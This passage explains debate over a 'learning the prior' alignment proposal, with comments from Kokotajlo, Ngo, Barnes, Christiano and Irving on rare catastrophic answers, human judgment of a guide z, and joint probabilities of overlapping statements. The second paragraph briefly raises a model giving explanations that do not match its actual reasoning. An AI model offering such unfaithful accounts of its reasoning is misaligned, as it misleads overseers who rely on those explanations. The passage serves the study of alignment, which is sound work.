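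Daniel Kokotajlo raises the possibility of rare but catastrophic answers. Suppose a model trains on N human answers, then answers 10N questions, and each of its answers has a 1/(10N) chance of being disastrous. The chance of at least one disastrous answer is about 10% over N questions, but about 63% over 10N. Christiano agrees that random samples guarantee only average quality and that rare failures need a separate solution.

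Richard Ngo, commenting on Barnes's post, doubts that people can judge the plausibility of even fairly simple claims. Barnes answers that there is no better prior than that of a person with AI assistance, who could still defer to the network's prior if it seemed better. Ngo also asks why not train a model to explain its predictions and penalize suspicious explanations. Barnes replies that such explanations may not match the model's reasoning, whereas z is judged by how well people predict when they use it.

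A guide containing everything a network can learn might be too long to read, or impossible to put into words. Barnes suggests that the guide, z, could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. But labeling a snow detector as a husky detector would fit the training data just as well, so people would have to notice that the detector doesn't respond to ears, tails or fur. This brings back the difficulty of explaining a network's internals. Christiano later wrote that z might have to look much like a network's weights, and that the proposal may partly restate the original problem.

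Even if people could read z, they would have to judge how likely it is that all of it is true. In *learning the smooth prior*, Geoffrey Irving imagines several near-identical statements about huskies, each with a probability of about 90%. The probability that all of them are true is still about 90%, because if one is true, the others almost certainly are too. Adding an unrelated statement with the same probability, that tomatoes are usually red, lowers the joint probability to about 81%. A large z would contain a huge number of statements that overlap to varying degrees.

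Irving hopes judgments about small groups of statements might be enough to estimate the whole, but pairs alone are not enough. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the statements "the first coin shows heads", "the second coin shows heads" and "the coins match" are all true together with probability 1/4, and so are any two of them. If the third statement is instead "the coins differ", every pair still has probability 1/4, but all three can never be true together. Irving thinks an approximation with enough margin for error might work, though he isn't sure the proposal as a whole does. Barnes likewise calls it more a research proposal than an algorithm.
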